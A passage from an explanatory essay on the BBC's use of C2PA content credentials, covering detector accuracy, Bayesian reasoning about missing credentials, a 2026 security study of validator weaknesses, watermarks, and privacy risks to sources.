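The BBC has had more success in bringing organisations together to discuss media provenance. In October 2024, BBC Research & Development and Media Cluster Norway hosted 70 people from 30 organisations and 15 countries at the BBC in Salford. In April 2026, a similar summit in Toronto drew more than 100 experts from 67 organisations. IPTC, the BBC and Media Cluster Norway then planned another for Bergen that September.

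The Asia-Pacific Broadcasting Union organised the next meeting, in Tokyo on 13 October 2026, with help from IPTC and Japan's NHK Foundation. Halford had a point here, since Asia-Pacific broadcasters were now promoting C2PA themselves. In an account of the meeting, Kodera argues that the standard's role has reversed, because people once hoped signatures would expose fakes and the task now is to sign what is real. This is not a reversal for the BBC, as the Origin engineers had made the same argument in 2020.

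Kodera also discusses Ukraine's public broadcaster, Suspilne, which had to decide how to respond to wartime disinformation. Suspilne introduced Content Credentials in July 2026 using C2PA's new trust list, although IPTC doesn't name it among the verified publishers. Japanese broadcasters can't yet send these credentials over the air with their programmes.

The British government has also begun a trial. Government Communications announced in *Content Credentials* on 6 October 2026 that it would test the credentials on some of its digital content over the following weeks. People can check a file with Adobe's free Inspect tool if it still has its manifest, but a copy saved from the government's Instagram account may well have lost it.

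## How well provenance records work against synthetic media

In making the BBC's case for provenance, Bevan and colleagues argue that nobody can yet identify fabricated media accurately and consistently enough for broadcast. They would therefore rather tell audiences who made a picture, how, and whether AI was involved, and let them decide whether to trust it. The BBC summarised this approach in the title of a March 2024 blog post, *Mark the good stuff*, which The Living Library excerpted.

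Without a provenance mark to rely on, the BBC could do little about a fake BBC report that circulated in April 2022. The report carried the BBC's logo and watermark and blamed Ukraine for a missile attack that killed 57 people at a station in Donbas. "The only thing we could do was tweet denials," Laura Ellis, the BBC's head of technology forecasting, told IBC.

The judgement about detectors still looks right. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* compares published results for software that detects AI-generated images. CoDA, a detector from 2026, was about 98% accurate on one standard test but only 78% accurate on unfamiliar subject matter. DRCT, from 2024, scored 90% overall and 64% on re-digitised images, such as a photograph of a screen.

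Even an accurate detector can flag more genuine clips than fake ones if most of the clips a newsroom receives are genuine. Suppose 20 of 1,000 incoming clips are fake and a detector is right 95% of the time. It catches 19 of the fakes, but it also flags 49 genuine clips. People also have trouble spotting deepfakes. The Royal Society's *Generative AI, content provenance and a public service internet*, a note on a workshop it held with the BBC in 2022, describes experiments in which participants were no more likely to notice something odd in a deepfake of Tom Cruise than in genuine videos.

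The BBC is still pursuing detection. BBC R&D's *Deepfake detection for journalism* (2025) describes work on its own models with partners including the universities of Oxford and Surrey. The BBC's *Increasing trust in content* (2023) distinguishes "declared" provenance, which a file's maker puts into it, from "inferred" provenance, which someone works out from traces in the file. Newsrooms have to infer the provenance of files that arrive with none declared.

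### Four kinds of picture

A picture can be genuine or synthetic, and it can reach the viewer with a valid record or without one.

| Picture | What a validator finds | What the record settles |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine and signed | A valid record from a camera or publisher | Who vouches for the picture, and that the signed content hasn't changed |
| Genuine and unsigned | No record | Nothing |
| Synthetic and labelled | A valid record that declares the use of AI | That the signer says AI made or altered the picture |
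| Synthetic and unlabelled | No record | Nothing |

The BBC cares most about genuine, signed material, but the first item it signed, a cemetery video from Haiti, turned out to be partly misleading. According to a correction dated 28 March 2024 in BBC News' *Transparency tool launched by BBC Verify*, a social media user had added some of the gunfire on the soundtrack from an older, unrelated video. The BBC muted that passage and updated its commentary.

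Nothing in the correction suggests that the user needed AI, but a synthetic soundtrack would also have passed the BBC's checks. The signature tied the BBC's account of those checks to the file. That account was wrong, but the signature made it clear who had to correct it.

C2PA has a field that distinguishes files generated by a model from those captured by a device or edited by a person. A record can also identify the model and mark the region of an image that AI changed. These details matter because a label can mislead. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report from January 2026, warns of "reversal" attacks, which make genuine content look synthetic or synthetic content look genuine. If someone makes a trivial AI edit to a real photograph, a viewer who sees only the word "AI" may dismiss the whole photograph. Microsoft recommends showing where the edits are.

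A forger can avoid the label by using a tool that never adds a manifest or by removing the manifest. C2PA acknowledges in its security guidance that it offers no protection against complete removal. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a manifest as "evidence of provenance when present and silent when absent". That is true today, but a missing manifest could become informative if most genuine pictures had one.

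### What a missing credential tells a viewer

This can be worked out with some illustrative figures. Let $g$ be the share of genuine images that reach viewers with a valid credential, and assume that fakes never carry one. All the fakes then lack a credential, along with a share $1-g$ of the genuine images. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an image without a credential is fake are

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{1}{1-g}$$

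Suppose that 100 images out of 1,000 are fake, so the odds before anyone looks for a credential are 1 to 9.

| Genuine images with a credential | Genuine images without one | Fakes without one | Odds of a fake multiply by | Chance that an image without a credential is fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 882 | 100 | 1.02 | 10.2% |
| 45% | 495 | 100 | 1.8 | 16.8% |
| 90% | 90 | 100 | 10 | 52.6% |

When 2% of genuine images carry credentials, a missing credential barely changes the odds that an image is not genuine, and IPTC found an even lower rate, 0.54%, on news sites in November 2026. At 90%, a missing credential raises those odds tenfold. In the middle row, people sign 90% of genuine images but platforms strip the credentials from half of them. Most of the benefit disappears because it depends on the share of genuine images that still have credentials when they reach the viewer.

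Getting near 90% would take years. Apple introduced Apple Reference Image, its own system for proving that photographs are unaltered, with the iPhone 18 Pro in September 2026. Hany Farid, an expert on deepfakes, told Axios that significant adoption would take time because people need new phones and must choose to use the feature (*Apple bets on "ambient AI" without the always-recording baggage*, 2026).

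A single publisher could make a missing signature useful evidence much sooner. If 99% of the BBC's real videos reached viewers with the BBC's signature intact, a missing signature on a video with a BBC logo would multiply the odds that it was fake by 100, even if hardly anyone else signed anything. This would have helped with the fake report from Donbas, and it is the best argument for the BBC to sign everything it publishes. It would work only if viewers or their software knew that the BBC always signs.

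### The 2026 security analysis

The calculation also depends on fakes never carrying a valid credential. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) found that C2PA can't yet guarantee this. The team came from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, the US National Security Agency and Hacker Factor, a computer forensics company.

Neal Krawetz, the founder of Hacker Factor, has evaluated C2PA since 2021, according to UMBC (2026). He also provides a photo-analysis service, another way of checking pictures. The paper has an NSA co-author, but that doesn't make it official policy. In January 2025 the NSA and partner agencies had published favourable guidance on Content Credentials, including a version of them backed up by watermarks and fingerprints.

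The main study analysed version 2.2 of the standard, and its summary extends the criticism to versions 2.3 and 2.4. The researchers wrote a formal model of C2PA's core protocols, a mathematical description precise enough to show whether the signing tool and the validator can end up with different information. They also tested widely used validators and reviewed the conformance programme. They judged C2PA against five goals.

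| Security goal | What it requires | Who set it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim integrity | Validators detect tampering with the credentials | C2PA |
| Weak file integrity | Validators detect changes to the parts of the file that the hash covers | C2PA |
| Time-stamp agreement | The signing tool and the validator agree on the time-stamp | The researchers |
| Validator consistency | Validators with the same version and trust lists reach the same result | The researchers |
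| Strong file integrity | Validators detect a change to any part of the file | The researchers |

C2PA met none of the five goals. Its failures on the first two are harder to excuse because it set those goals itself. It never promised to meet the other three, though the researchers argue that any such system needs to.

C2PA makes it optional for validators to check whether an issuer has revoked a certificate, for example because someone has obtained the signing key. A forger can therefore go on using a compromised key. According to Golaszewski and colleagues, this violates all five goals.

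Nikon added Content Credentials to its Z6 III camera in August 2025, and Adam Horshack then demonstrated that the camera could sign an AI image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate that November. When the researchers checked the image months later, Adobe's Inspect tool still reported the signature as valid, while Verifieddit, another approved validator, reported it as invalid. Neither tool showed that the certificate had been revoked. Anyone using Adobe's tool would therefore have seen a synthetic picture with a valid record from a real camera, a case the calculation assumed would never happen.

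The researchers also found that approved validators contradicted each other on other images, including on whether AI had made them. This is bad for a news publisher, because a reader who gets conflicting answers about a BBC picture may blame the BBC.

Time-stamps are another weakness. A trusted time-stamp is supposed to show when someone signed a file, but the researchers found that an attacker could replace it without validators detecting the change. For news organisations, a picture's date often matters more than whether it is synthetic. IPTC gives the example of someone passing off a ten-year-old video of electoral fraud in one country as evidence of fraud in a current election elsewhere.

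A photograph's recorded location can be unreliable too. The standard lets a signer leave some parts of a file unprotected, partly so that people can remove private details later. Google's Pixel 10 Pro left the location unprotected, and the researchers changed it on a test photograph. An approved validator displayed the false location without a warning.

Some records also stop working with age. An image from an Arizona government trial passed its checks in January 2025 and failed them a year later, although the file hadn't changed. The researchers attribute such failures partly to expired certificates. A broadcaster that wants to use signed footage from its archive needs records that last for decades.

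A product approved by C2PA's conformance programme can still have these problems. The programme relied largely on what companies reported about their own products, and it set no security requirements for validators.

The researchers conclude that C2PA "should not yet be relied upon for high-stakes uses", including journalism. This warning applies to the BBC, which helped found C2PA for journalism.

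The seriousness of the warning depends on what the BBC uses the records for. None of the four worked examples in the researchers' summary alters a picture while keeping an honest publisher's signature intact, and they describe the underlying cryptography as "battle tested". The BBC can therefore still benefit from signing what it publishes, as long as it protects its key. Relying on records in footage from strangers would be much riskier. BBC Verify most wants to know the date, place and camera for such footage, and the study found weaknesses in the evidence for all three, so journalists should keep checking it by hand.

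### Fixes so far, and the case for watermarks

Golaszewski and colleagues report that version 2.3, from January 2026, and the Pixel 10 Pro include some of their suggestions, but they don't list these in their summary. Version 2.4, from April, addressed none of their concerns. Version 2.5 followed in October, but nobody appears to have repeated the tests on it, so it is unclear whether it closes the gaps. C2PA doesn't seem to have replied to the study directly.

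Some recent changes are improvements. According to *Media Integrity and Authentication*, version 2.3 introduced certificates that reflect how secure the signing device is, so a validator could treat a well-protected phone differently from a poorly protected camera. Lynch and Hanna (2025), writing for Google, say the Pixel 10 can produce trusted time-stamps on the phone itself and that its camera app has the conformance programme's highest security rating.

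But a high rating doesn't rule out forgery. In August 2026 the security researcher David Buchanan showed that an attacker with full control of an Android phone could get it to sign fabricated images. Google acknowledged the weakness but judged a fix infeasible.

Microsoft's report recommends linking signed records, called manifests, to imperceptible watermarks. Such a watermark is a pattern of tiny changes to a picture or sound that software can detect even after some editing. It usually carries little more than an identification number. The publisher signs a manifest, stores a copy online and hides the number in the picture. If a website later strips the manifest, a validator can read the number, retrieve the stored copy and check its signature.

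In the earlier example, stripping reduced the share of genuine images with credentials from 90% to 45%. If watermarks recovered four-fifths of the lost records, the share would rise to 81%, and a missing credential would multiply the odds of a fake by about five instead of 1.8. These figures are illustrative. Watermarks would not help identify genuine pictures that nobody signed or marked.

A fingerprint is a short description of a picture that software computes and then checks against a database for a match. It stays similar when the picture is resized or recompressed. Fingerprinting adds nothing to the picture, so a forger has no mark to remove. But Microsoft concludes that fingerprints can't give high-confidence results and would be expensive to use at scale. It recommends them for manual investigations in high-risk cases.

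Bevan and colleagues also favoured combining records, watermarks and fingerprints in 2024, so Microsoft's findings support the BBC's approach more than relying on C2PA alone. Microsoft helped found C2PA and has an interest in its success, but it openly acknowledges the limits in its report. It says that conventional offline cameras can't produce high-confidence records without secure hardware. It also warns against opening watermark detectors to the public without extra safeguards, because attackers could use them to test ways of defeating the watermark.

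### Risks to sources and photographers

A detailed provenance record can expose the person who made a picture. WITNESS's *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, a 2026 report by a human rights organisation that works with video, examines how provenance systems could make surveillance easier. Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* retells one of the report's scenarios, in which a filmmaker uses C2PA software because her distributors require it. By default, the software attaches her account details to every file she exports, and she has never opened the advanced settings panel where she could turn this off.

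C2PA says its system is voluntary, and C2PA (2025) lists privacy and human rights among its design aims. Adding a name is also optional. But the filmmaker has little choice if her distributors insist on credentials. Paquin (2026), in *Privacy for C2PA signers*, suggests that platforms could favour media with a verified origin, which would put pressure on everyone else to use credentials too.

Google's technical answer is the Pixel 10's certificates, which Lynch and Hanna say nobody can use to connect images with each other or with the person who took them. *Privacy and security challenges of content provenance and authenticity systems* (McCollum, 2026) compared the research by WITNESS and UMBC and found that giving every photograph its own certificate isn't enough, because other details in the manifest, such as software versions and the sequence of edits, can link pictures to the same device.

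McCollum notes that websites that check uploaded files receive the whole file and the user's internet address. A journalist investigating a leaked video might not want a third party to have either.

Some security fixes could weaken privacy. C2PA made revocation checks optional because they can expose users, and it allowed parts of a file to be left unprotected so that people could remove their location. Golaszewski and colleagues think C2PA can have both security and privacy. They suggest that validators download lists of revoked certificates, which the standard currently forbids, and that people add further signatures when they remove private details.

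A newsroom can protect its sources more simply by removing the original record before publication and signing the picture in its own name. Readers then lose the link back to the camera and have to trust the newsroom's checks, but when the source is filming in a war zone, the protection usually matters more.

### Dismissing genuine footage

If people come to expect credentials, real footage without them will be easier to dismiss. Participants in the Royal Society and BBC workshop raised this danger in 2022 and connected it with the "liar's dividend", in which someone escapes blame by calling genuine evidence fake. For example, a politician caught on video by an old phone that doesn't add credentials could cite their absence to cast doubt on the footage.

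The calculation shows why this objection gets stronger as C2PA succeeds. When 90% of genuine images have a credential, an image without one is more likely than not to be fake, but 90 of the 190 images without one are still genuine. Many of those 90 would come from people with old phones or people who had turned credentials off for their own safety. WITNESS expects that a significant share of online content will always lack traceable provenance.

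The workshop participants also considered the risks of doing nothing, since people were already falsely accusing news organisations of doctoring photographs. A publisher with signed originals can answer such accusations. Microsoft suggests that companies agree on how to display unsigned material and teach people what a missing record means, so that viewers don't automatically discredit it. This is sensible, but a label will have limited effect if unsigned material really has become less likely to be genuine.

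Newsrooms can help more directly by checking unsigned footage and signing their findings, as BBC Verify did. This gives a bystander's video a credential and gives viewers someone to hold responsible if the checks were wrong. But a journalist has to spend time on every clip, and videos that no newsroom picks up stay unsigned.
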